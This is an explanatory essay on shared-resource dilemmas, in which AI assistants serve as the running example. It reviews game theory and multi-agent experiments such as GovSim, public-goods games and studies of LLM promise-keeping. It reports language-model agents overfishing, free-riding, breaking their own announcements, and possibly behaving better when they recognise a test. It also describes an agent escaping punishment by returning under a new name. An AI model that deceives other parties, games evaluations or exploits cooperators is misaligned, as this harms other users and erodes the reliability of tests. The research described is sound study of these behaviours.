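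The change between widths of 10 and 20 fits the prediction closely. Students in the three widest versions still bought some chips, though the model predicts they would buy none. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this partly to the chips' low price. People also mostly kept their pledges in the kind of game where doing so was in their interest, and kept them much less often in the other kind.

Real negotiators face a harder problem than the students, who were equal in wealth and knew the exact odds. Countries differ in wealth, and nobody knows the probability distribution of a climate threshold. A later experiment on warning signals, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, suggests that scientists may need to narrow the uncertainty to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value before groups act. Even a narrow warning range didn't guarantee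 success, because groups didn't aim for the top of it as a precaution.

A threshold also makes a commons a coordination problem only if a single user's choice can affect whether the threshold is crossed. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of large emitters such as China and the United States. If one of them were confident that enough others would cut their emissions, it would gain by cutting its own, because that could prevent the catastrophe. A small country, or one of ten thousand assistants using a database, cannot have this effect.

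Barrett and Dannenberg write that when uncertainty is large, countries need ways to enforce a climate agreement. Their example is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The threshold experiments therefore support the coordination view for commons with visible limits and the conflict-of-interest view for commons without them.

### Catching, sharing and repairing

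A commons can also contain several problems with different payoffs. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) distinguishes appropriation problems, which concern the use of a resource, from provision problems, which concern its upkeep. The appropriation problem in Hardin's story is how much everyone takes in total. Users may also face an assignment problem over who uses which part of the resource, or when.

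Suppose two fishers choose between two spots. The good one yields a catch of 10, the poor one yields 6, and fishers at the same spot divide its catch equally. If both choose the good spot, each gets 5, so either would do better by moving to the poor one. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which they fish in different places. Each prefers the good spot, but a custom such as first come, first served can settle who gets it, and neither fisher would then gain by ignoring the custom.

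A larger difference between the spots would make the custom harder to keep. If the good spot yields 14 and the poor one 6, a fisher who joins the other at the good spot gets 7 instead of 6, so both go there. Taking turns would give each an average of 10, but the one whose turn it is at the poor spot gains 1 by breaking the rule.

Providing and maintaining a commons can also involve different kinds of game. Suppose two farmers use an irrigation canal that silts up. A clear canal is worth 5 to each of them, and clearing it takes labour they value at 4, or 2 each if they share the work. Which game they are playing depends on how the work can be divided.

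| How the job divides | Both work | One works (worker, other) | Neither works | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One farmer can do it all | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 | Chicken |
| It takes two people at once | 3, 3 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | Stag hunt |
| Each half cleared is worth 1.5 to both and costs 2 | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the last row, a fully clear canal is worth 3 to each farmer instead of 5. A village could easily have all three kinds of canal, each needing a different remedy, and asking only whether its irrigation system is "a prisoner's dilemma" would miss the differences.

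### Short horizons and hidden defections

The argument from repetition works only if the players care about future rounds. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In laboratory games of known length, people often cooperate for a while anyway, but Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation typically collapses near the end. An assistant that queries a database once for one user has no later rounds, so repetition gives it no reason to cooperate.

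One reply is that we should look at the user or company running the assistant rather than the single session. A company whose assistants query the same database every day for years has a high discount factor even if each session lasts a minute. But this helps only if the other users respond to the company's record and the company passes the incentive on to its assistants.

Impatience can also ruin a resource without a social dilemma. Taylor describes a sole owner of a whale stock who values future income so little that killing every whale is the most profitable plan. If several owners shared that impatience, extinction would not be a tragedy in Hardin's sense, because none of them would have preferred restraint.

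Hidden defections weaken repetition even among patient players. Suppose a partner notices a defection, and traces it to the right player, with probability *q*, and otherwise carries on cooperating. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is then an equilibrium only if

*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

If the partner notices every defection, the threshold is still 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the partner notices half of them (*q* = 0.5) and to 0.91 if the partner notices one in ten (*q* = 0.1). When cheating is rarely noticed, the game may therefore no longer be a stag hunt, even if the partners expect a long relationship.

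Experiments on imperfect information have had mixed results. In work covered by the survey, Aoyagi and colleagues gave players reports of their partner's choice that were wrong 10% of the time. With *d* at 0.9, experienced players opened by cooperating in 61% of games when each saw only their own report, compared with 65% when they saw the actual choices. Players became more lenient with the unreliable reports, often waiting for two or three bad ones in a row before punishing.

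In a smaller experiment with 16 people, Feinberg and Snyder sometimes altered players' payoffs, so a bad result could come from either the other player's defection or the experimenters' interference. People cooperated in 68% of choices when the experimenters revealed the alterations afterwards and in 21% when they didn't. The small sample makes the size of the drop uncertain, but the two studies suggest that people can cope with occasional errors and do worse when they can't tell cheating from bad luck.

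### Crowds, strangers and copies

Larger groups need more trust. Suppose the original four-agent commons repeats, with *d* at 0.75, and each assistant either always takes or holds back until somebody takes, so one persistent taker ends everyone's restraint. An assistant should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a one in six chance that all three others will start by holding back. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 55% sure of each.

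If the group grows while each unit taken still does a total harm of 8, spread over more users, cooperation requires more confidence in the others. With ten assistants, each must be about 86% sure that each of the others will cooperate, and with a hundred, about 99% sure. Taylor thought this growing difficulty of conditional cooperation was the effect of group size to take most seriously, ahead of the older argument that each member's share of the benefit shrinks.

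Cooperation is also harder to sustain when partners change. In theory, strangers can still cooperate if everyone who suffers a defection starts defecting too, because the breakdown eventually reaches the person who began it. Duffy and Ochs tested this by randomly pairing people within groups of 6 and 14, with *d* at 0.9. Cooperation fell to the level of single-round games, whereas fixed pairs with the same payoffs kept cooperating. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, but their payoffs made cooperation fairly attractive even in a single round.

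Information about individuals helps people cooperate. When Camera and Casari let everyone in a group of four see who had done what, people cooperated in the second round with 89% of new partners who had cooperated with somebody else in the first, and with 62% of those who had defected. If the partner was the same person as before, the figures were 96% and 40%. People punished on behalf of others, but much harder when they had been the victims themselves. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) also emphasises that cooperation in large populations depends on what agents know about one another and on which rewards and punishments are feasible.

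Unlike most fishers, a software agent that has overused a database can shut down and return under a new name with a clean record. The other users then can't punish the right agent, just as when a defection is hidden, so the formula above applies with *q* as the chance that they recognise the returning agent.

Copying can also defeat a fair convention in a commons with a limit. Suppose the four assistants draw lots for the two safe places, so each has an even chance of getting one. If one user enters three extra copies, that user holds four of the seven entries and has an 86% chance of winning at least one place, while each other user's chance falls to 29%. The user hasn't broken the convention, because it gives every assistant an entry and doesn't limit how many assistants one person may send.

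The other users could respond by tying each entry to a person or company and by starting newcomers on a small quota until they build up a record. Both measures can restore the conditions for coordination, but somebody must check identities and refuse entry to those who fail.

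## Why AI agents deplete shared resources, and whether more capable ones do better

An AI assistant may overload a shared database because it misjudges how many requests the database can handle. It may also know the limit but expect the other assistants to exceed it, so that holding back would gain its user nothing. Or it may take more even though it expects the others to respect the limit, because its user benefits. The first reason is an error, while the other two are the fear and greed of the prisoner's dilemma.

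Whether more capable agents will do better depends on why agents deplete shared resources. Hammond and colleagues forecast improvement for miscoordination but not for conflict. Greater skill should reduce agents' errors and their doubts about each other, but it doesn't reduce the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

Language models make the causes easier to tell apart, because researchers can question them about the rules and read the reasons they give.

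### Five fishers and a lake

The most detailed evidence comes from GovSim, the simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite in their case study of common resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts five agents, all running the same language model, in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The agents then learn who caught what and discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

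Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds send flocks to a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river.

The five agents can safely catch 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, because the other 50 tons double back to 100. Over a year each would catch 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets about 20. Suppose an agent must choose once between taking 10 tons every month and taking all it can at the start, and that the other four all make the same choice as one another. Its total catch in tons would be:

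| | The others take 10 each | The others take all they can |
|---|---|---|
| **It takes 10** | 120 | about 10 |
| **It takes all it can** | 60 | 20 |

Greed is minus 60 here and fear is 10, so this is a stag hunt. Even a completely selfish agent should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that the others will. If a group empties the lake in the first month, then either it has made a mistake or its members trust each other very little.

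Greed can still matter in GovSim. An agent that knew the twelfth month was the last could take 10 tons for eleven months and then 60, for a total of 170. But each agent is only instructed to maximise its income "over many months". An agent could also take 12 tons every month, for a total of 144 over the year, if the other four each cut their catch to 9.5 to save the lake.

### Results from GovSim

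Most of the smaller models emptied the resource within a month or two. Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The table gives the share of runs in which they did so. Each scenario had five runs, so 20% means one run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
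| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The larger models did better, as we would expect if error or doubt caused the collapses. The differences between scenarios are also evidence of error. GPT-4-turbo always saved the lake and never the pasture, while Claude 3 Opus usually saved the pasture and never the river. An agent that only wanted more for itself should have behaved the same way in all three, because the payoffs are the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing scenario is easier because an agent only has to keep track of the fish, whereas a shepherd has to keep track of both sheep and grass.

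Even the best model made mistakes, though not always by taking too much. In the fishery, GPT-4o hardly ever took more than a sustainable share and would look perfect if judged only on survival, but it caught only about 59% of what the lake could have yielded.

To find out what the models lacked, the researchers gave them 150 problems on each of four skills and compared the models' accuracy with how long their groups survived. The right-hand column shows the share of the variation in survival time that each score accounts for, from 0 to 1.

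| Skill | R² |
|---|---|
| Predicting how the resource will change | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable catch alone, without discussion | 0.92 |
| Calculating the sustainable catch when told that everyone takes the same | 0.76 |
| Calculating it without being told what the others will do | 0.82 |

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. The correlations are consistent with this, but they may partly reflect general ability, which could improve every score. A low score on the second skill also has two possible causes, since a model that miscalculates and a model that knowingly overfishes would both choose too large a catch. We could tell them apart by checking whether a model that asks for 20 tons had correctly calculated a limit of 10.

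When the models chose a catch alone, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time, yet groups of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agents kept the lake from being depleted in every run. The agents' ability to calculate doesn't fully explain this result, so the group discussion must have supplied something that they lacked individually.

### Removing talk, supplying the answer and adding a greedy agent

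Piatti and colleagues tested the value of discussion by removing the chat for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without it, agents overused the resource about 22% more. When they could chat, over half of their messages were negotiation, and they mostly agreed on limits at or below the sustainable one. Only about 1% of messages were in the category that combined excuses and punishments. The agents therefore seem to have kept their agreements without much threat of retaliation, as hunters in a stag hunt can.

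The researchers also tried universalisation, the practice in moral philosophy of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku went from never surviving to always surviving.

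Moral reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the sentence stated the sustainable catch, which many of the agents couldn't calculate themselves. The improvement is therefore better evidence that they had miscalculated than that their values changed. A selfish agent might respond to the sentence too, since it would lose most of its income by overfishing. The sentence also didn't help every group. In the pasture it again stated the safe number, but it never prevented collapse for the Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B groups.

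In a further experiment, four GPT-4o agents managed a resource for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to make money, take risks and not care whether any fish remained. The share of groups that survived the year fell from 53% to 33%. Only the fishery groups survived, and all of them did.

In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others talked to it. This is encouraging, but greed written into a prompt may be weaker than greed acquired through training, because the rest of the conversation, including four agents arguing for restraint, also influences the agent.

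### Other models, and a house full of rubbish

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiments and found the same pattern of successes and failures among the models both studies tested. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months without help and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, emptied the lake in the first month, but it caught the full 120 tons when given the universalisation sentence, which gives the safe amount to catch.

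Another version of the fishery game kept the same mathematics but changed the story. Five housemates had to remove rubbish that piled up each month, and the house became unlivable if they removed too little. Of the 11 models that played both versions, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the rubbish game. Small models such as Llama-3-8B, which had emptied the lake within two months, lasted the full year in the rubbish game.

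Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may treat losses differently from gains. They also noticed that the housemates discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did, and suspect that the models learned this from text about household chores. If so, a model can manage a commons well without understanding it better than a model that depletes one, as long as the behaviour it associates with the scenario happens to be sustainable.

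The replication also mixed strong and weak models:

| Group | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Four DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o-mini | 12 months |
| Three DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 months |
| Two DeepSeek-V3, three GPT-4o-mini | 1 month |
| Four GPT-4-turbo, one GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 months |

The GPT-4o-mini agents typically took too much in the first month, before anyone had spoken, and cut back after the others objected. One explained that it had caught 20 tons because this might help it get ahead, and offered to take 10 the next month if everyone else did. Its stated motive was greed, but an agent that stops after one conversation behaves more like a player in a stag hunt, who cooperates once they expect others to.

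The offer might not have been enough to save the lake. If the other four had caught 10 tons each, the group would have taken 60 tons, leaving 40, which would have grown back to only 80. Another month at 10 tons each would have reduced the lake to 60 after regrowth. To get back to 100, the five would have had to take only 30 tons between them. The more capable DeepSeek-V3 agents did take less than their share when necessary, giving up fish to make up for the others' mistake.

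### A game in which free-riding pays

GovSim is a weak test of greed because an agent that overfishes soon hurts itself. In a public-goods game, players can gain in every round by letting the others contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven copies of a model played such a game for 15 rounds.

Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents share one pot, each token an agent puts in returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, so an agent earns the most in any single round by giving nothing. But the group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token given.

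Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

The researchers compared four conventional language models with OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

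| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
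| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

People who played the game this one is based on contributed about 18 tokens on average. The o1-mini agents contributed little and gave the textbook reason, in one case that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This was correct for a single round, but it left the group worse off. The o1-mini agents earned 39.8 tokens a round, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48.1.

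Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation and may undermine it. Similarly, the laboratory players Dal Bó and Fréchette studied learned with experience to defect in games where cooperation couldn't last.

The evidence that reasoning itself is responsible is weaker than the table suggests. All the reasoning models came from one company, so they may share other features of their training. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini results each come from a single run. The cleanest comparison is between o3-mini's three settings, which differ only in the amount of reasoning. The average contribution rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although free-riding didn't follow a steady pattern. At the low and medium settings, the model mostly kept to a fixed contribution whatever happened, while at the high setting it swung between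 generosity and free-riding.

These results fit with GovSim because the two games have different incentives. A model that understands GovSim's lake will see that overfishing ruins its own income, whereas one that understands the public-goods game will see that it can gain by giving nothing. Whether it does so depends on something other than understanding.

### Six games side by side

A larger study, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), lets us compare the causes across games. It used GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 risks that involved strategic interaction from a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks, and to write stories that turned them into two-player games. The current version has 1,535 stories, down from 2,009 in an earlier one.

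In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Each of fifteen models played every story once against a copy of itself, without communicating. The researchers counted how often the two sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

The stories use six games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken and a pure coordination game like choosing a side of the road. The fifth is the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The sixth, No Conflict, served as a check. On average, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of stories. The table shows results for seven of the models in the four games whose motives are easiest to separate.

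| Model | Coordination (neither motive) | Stag hunt (fear) | Chicken (greed) | Prisoner's dilemma (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 31% | 91% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 72% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 85% | 91% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 26% | 87% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88% | 20% | 54% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73% | 79% | 71% | 77% |
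| **Average of all 15** | 80% | 57% | 77% | 47% |

In Chicken, the score sometimes also counts an outcome in which only one side yields, so it is a little generous.

General confusion doesn't explain every model's failures, because a confused model should do badly in all four games and some clearly don't. Gemini 3 Flash tends to cooperate when either fear or greed is the only motive to defect, but not when both are present. DeepSeek V3.2 usually defects in the stag hunt too, so doubt about the other player is enough to make it defect. Both models do well in the coordination game, where neither motive exists.

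Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its score. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma more often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models tested, almost always cooperated. The results give some support to Hammond and colleagues' forecast, because the stronger models mostly coordinate well when interests coincide. But they don't show that capability makes models greedier, because the strong models in the table have cooperation rates from 2% to 98% in the prisoner's dilemma. Differences in how companies train their models could easily matter more than capability.

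The researchers' attempts to help the models provide a more direct sign of greed. They told six models that an arrangement was in place, such as a mediator who recommends an action, an exchange of messages or a contract. On average, the mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, models told that the other side would swerve had less reason for caution and often drove straight on for the better payoff. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

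The study also suggests that a description alone is seldom enough to tell whether a strategic risk is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or another game, which limits how far we can rely on such labels. On average, each of the 604 risks fitted three of the six games. A race to deploy autonomous weapons, for example, is a prisoner's dilemma if each state most wants to be ahead, and a stag hunt if each most wants mutual limits but doesn't trust the other.

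### Cooperation by accident

A high score may not mean that a model has passed up a larger payoff for itself. Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs. The models chose mutual defection about 91% of the time, whereas with the stories they had cooperated 47% of the time on average. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect. It lowered the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken together by about 11 points on average, and by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

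So some models cooperate in the stories partly because they don't treat them as games. That could be a sign of good values, since a person who sees a weapons treaty as a moral question may also ignore the payoff table. Or it could mean that the model hasn't noticed what it could gain. Only in the second case should cooperation disappear as models get better at spotting opportunities.

Even the models' success in the coordination game depended partly on the order of the options. With the payoffs shown, they matched their copies in about 85% of cases, but often by choosing the option listed first. When the researchers shuffled the options, the figure fell by 10.5 percentage points. Agents from different companies would lose this advantage if they saw the options in different orders.

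Cecilia Elena Tilli makes the general case against such tests in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She argues that the models' training data probably includes famous games, so a model may repeat what it has read about the prisoner's dilemma instead of reasoning about its situation. She adds that rewording a game without altering it can change the result, as the rubbish and the missing stories did in the experiments above. And if an agent isn't competent enough to pursue a goal, its failure to exploit others can be mistaken for cooperation and give false reassurance.

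This last objection affects the evidence on both sides. The conventional models that gave generously in the public-goods game may have been less selfish than the reasoning models, or only less able to work out how to act selfishly. The small models that emptied the lake may not have been greedy. Tilli adds that current models' tendencies come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so those tendencies may be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes, such as trading.

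Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues found signs of such recognition in only 0.34% of cases when they checked the written reasoning of ten models, though a model could react to an artificial setting without mentioning it. The study's stories are closer to real decisions than a bare table of payoffs, but each is still a single choice between two options.

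Tilli proposes that researchers separately measure each property that produces cooperation, such as whether an agent keeps commitments at a cost, how much it values future rewards and whether it can model other agents. She also proposes that they distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do. She would still use simulations like GovSim to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

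A version of the lake could do this for the three causes of overuse. Researchers could first tell the agents the sustainable catch. If the overfishing stopped, that would point to error. If it continued, they could guarantee that the other four will take 10 tons each, to remove doubt about the others. Then they could announce that the next month is the last, so that an agent gains by taking 60 tons. An agent that overfishes only after this announcement understands the lake and trusts its neighbours, so a better forecast or a longer chat would not stop it.

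## What talk and conventions achieve without enforcement

Suppose the four assistants sharing a database each announce, before acting, whether they will hold back. People who see overuse as a failure to coordinate would expect this to help, while those who see it as a conflict of interest would expect each assistant to promise restraint and then overuse the database anyway. In theory, an announcement should be reliable in a stag hunt, because the speaker wants to do what it said, but should make no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

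### Promises a speaker wants to keep

Economists call an announcement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes two tests of whether a listener should believe such a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do what they announced. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

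They apply the tests to a prisoner's dilemma in which two colleagues each put high or low effort into a joint project.

| | B: high effort | B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If A promises high effort and B responds with high effort, A gets 7 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise isn't self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because A gains 2 from B's high effort whatever A plans to do. Even if B believes A, B does better with low effort.

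Their stag hunt has different payoffs from the earlier one, and the alternative to the stag is rabbits.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter whose promise is believed earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing, as in the earlier stag hunt.

But the promise fails the second test, because A would like B to believe it whether or not it is true. If A secretly plans to hunt rabbits, it gets 8 when B hunts the stag and 7 when B also hunts rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that B therefore learns nothing from such a promise, so talk shouldn't help. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. A small doubt could be enough to make talk fail, as Aumann argued, because with these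 payoffs B should hunt the stag only if it is more than 87.5% sure that A will.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested Aumann's conjecture experimentally. Stag hunt experiments generally support Farrell and Rabin. Players who can't communicate tend to settle on the risk-dominant choice, while players who exchange messages reach the better outcome more often.

Talk can also improve on a convention when the players want the same thing. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two people want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor diner at the railway station. The diner is the obvious place to meet, so without talking they may both go there and get a payoff of 1 each. If one of them names a good restaurant, they get 3 each.

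Talk is less reliable when the players prefer different equilibria. If one partner wants to go to the opera and the other to a prize fight, each may announce their own favourite, and the two announcements won't help them coordinate. Farrell and Rabin think a rigid convention may do better than talk in such cases. Users of a commons face the same problem when they must decide who gets the larger share.

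### How people respond to talk

People cooperate more after communicating, even in social dilemmas. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't.

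In Balliet's comparison, the effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for the other type of communication. Face-to-face discussion has also worked better in experiments than email, chat rooms and audio links. AI agents mostly exchange text, so the average for people may overstate the effect of communication among them.

Balliet also found that communication increased cooperation more in larger groups. Larger groups need more trust to sustain cooperation, so there may be more doubt for talk to remove. In repeated dilemmas, whether people communicated before or during the game made no statistically significant difference.

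A newer meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, used six decades of research on prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games to compare nine situational features. Sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most. People also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less. Purely selfish players in a game played once should ignore the size of the conflict, so this result also suggests that people respond to more than their own payoffs.

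In 1992, Elinor Ostrom and her Indiana University colleagues Walker and Gardner applied the question to shared resources in *Covenants with and without a Sword: Self-Governance Is Possible*. They examine a common assumption in political theory, that people who are strongly tempted to break a commitment can't make a credible one unless an outside agent enforces it. The title recalls Thomas Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words. Self-governance can include penalties that users impose on one another, so showing that it is possible doesn't show that promises alone are enough.

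### Why talk works better than the theory predicts

Talk may help because many people dislike breaking promises. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk achieved greater gains from trade than is theoretically possible for self-interested players with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. A dislike of breaking promises would also explain the advantage of face-to-face discussion, which makes promises easier to exchange.

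Alternatively, conversation may make people identify with the group and so care about its total payoff, in which case talk could help even if nobody promised anything. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by letting people listen to a discussion among outsiders, who can't make promises on behalf of the listeners' partners. If the listeners still cooperate more, promises can't be the whole explanation.

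Another reason talk helps in a single game may be that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday life, where they usually do meet again. When a prisoner's dilemma repeats, cooperation may already be an equilibrium, and talk can help the players find it. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010), in *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas*, studied strangers who made public statements before an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. If statements raise cooperation in such a game, this is consistent with standard theory. Antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, although nothing binds them to what they say, because rivals who meet in the market every month may be able to keep an agreement on prices.

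The players may not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all, and this is the explanation that matters most for the classification. Farrell and Rabin remark that the evidence suggests a prisoner's dilemma played for moderate stakes "is really a coordination game". People behave as if they want to cooperate only when the other player does.

A social norm could produce such preferences. Suppose both players in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 accept a norm of keeping agreements, and would feel a loss of 3 if they defected against a cooperator. This turns the game into a stag hunt, as a penalty of 3 would, but without enforcement. The message "I will cooperate" then becomes self-committing.

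However, this works only if enough people care about the norm. Suppose a share *m* of the population feels the loss and the rest always defect. A follower of the norm who meets a stranger gets an average of 3*m* by cooperating, if the other followers cooperate, and 1 + *m* by defecting. So cooperating is better only if more than half the population follows the norm. Talk may not help the followers find one another, because a person who plans to defect also wants to be taken for a follower.

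If this explanation is right, players in the experiments cared about something the money payoffs left out, so the results don't refute the theory that selfish players break promises in a prisoner's dilemma. A fishery could then be a coordination problem for villagers who would be ashamed to cheat and a conflict of interest for companies that would not.

### Promises between language models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do what they have announced, using nine models and six single-round games. The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make their own, and covered every possible pattern. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would really do. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios.

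This figure combines very different kinds of behaviour. In one of the games, a public-goods game, each player has 5 tokens and a selfish player again gives nothing. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini departed from their announcements in 83% of that game's scenarios. We would expect the same rate from a model that always gives nothing, because only one in six of the assigned announcements was zero.

In Weakest Link, players choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. Like Bryant's two workers, they want to match one another. The two models departed from their announcements in 83% of scenarios here too, but every departure raised the model's own payoff without harming the group. A model that always matched the lowest effort the others had announced would do the same. The same models ignored their own promises in the dilemma but apparently relied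 on the others' announcements in the coordination game, as Farrell and Rabin's tests would lead us to expect.

An assigned promise is a weak test of honesty because the model never chose to make it. In most of the 20,428 cases of promise-breaking the researchers examined, the model's written reasoning showed little or no awareness that it was breaking a promise. The models may simply have chosen the best payoff, though written reasoning can leave things out.

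The second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent planned privately, made a public announcement and then chose its action. They all then saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted one another. For groups made up of one model, the table shows how often agents broke their announcements, followed by their average payoff.

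| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | 5 | 0%; 5.00 | 15%; 0.62 | 25%; 2.44 |
| Fishing with a known limit | 3 | 54%; 1.15 | 74%; 1.12 | 10%; 2.05 |
| Public goods | 7.5 | 20%; 5.59 | 26%; 5.15 | 88%; 5.38 |
| Diner's Dilemma | 3 | 27%; 2.00 | 97%; 2.00 | 98%; 2.99 |

The first and last rows fit the theory best. In Weakest Link, no agent gains by overstating how hard it will work, because its payoff doesn't improve when the others work harder than it does. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so they come out 3.8 ahead whatever the others order. Everyone gets 2 if they all order the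 expensive dish, and 3 if they all order the cheap one.

Agents can keep their promises without cooperating. GPT-5.2 kept 85% of its announcements in Weakest Link but earned an average of 0.62 out of a possible 5, so its groups must mostly have settled on low effort or failed to match each other's effort. A truthful announcement of low effort gives the others a reason to make little effort too. This is a coordination failure in the economists' strict sense, and the agents could have used their announcements to escape it.

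In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. Breaking their announcements hurt no one, and they earned almost the maximum joint payoff.

The Claude agents became more honest without cooperating more. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all of them promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. In the second round they broke only 6% of their announcements, but their payoff stayed at 2 because they now announced the expensive dish and ordered it.

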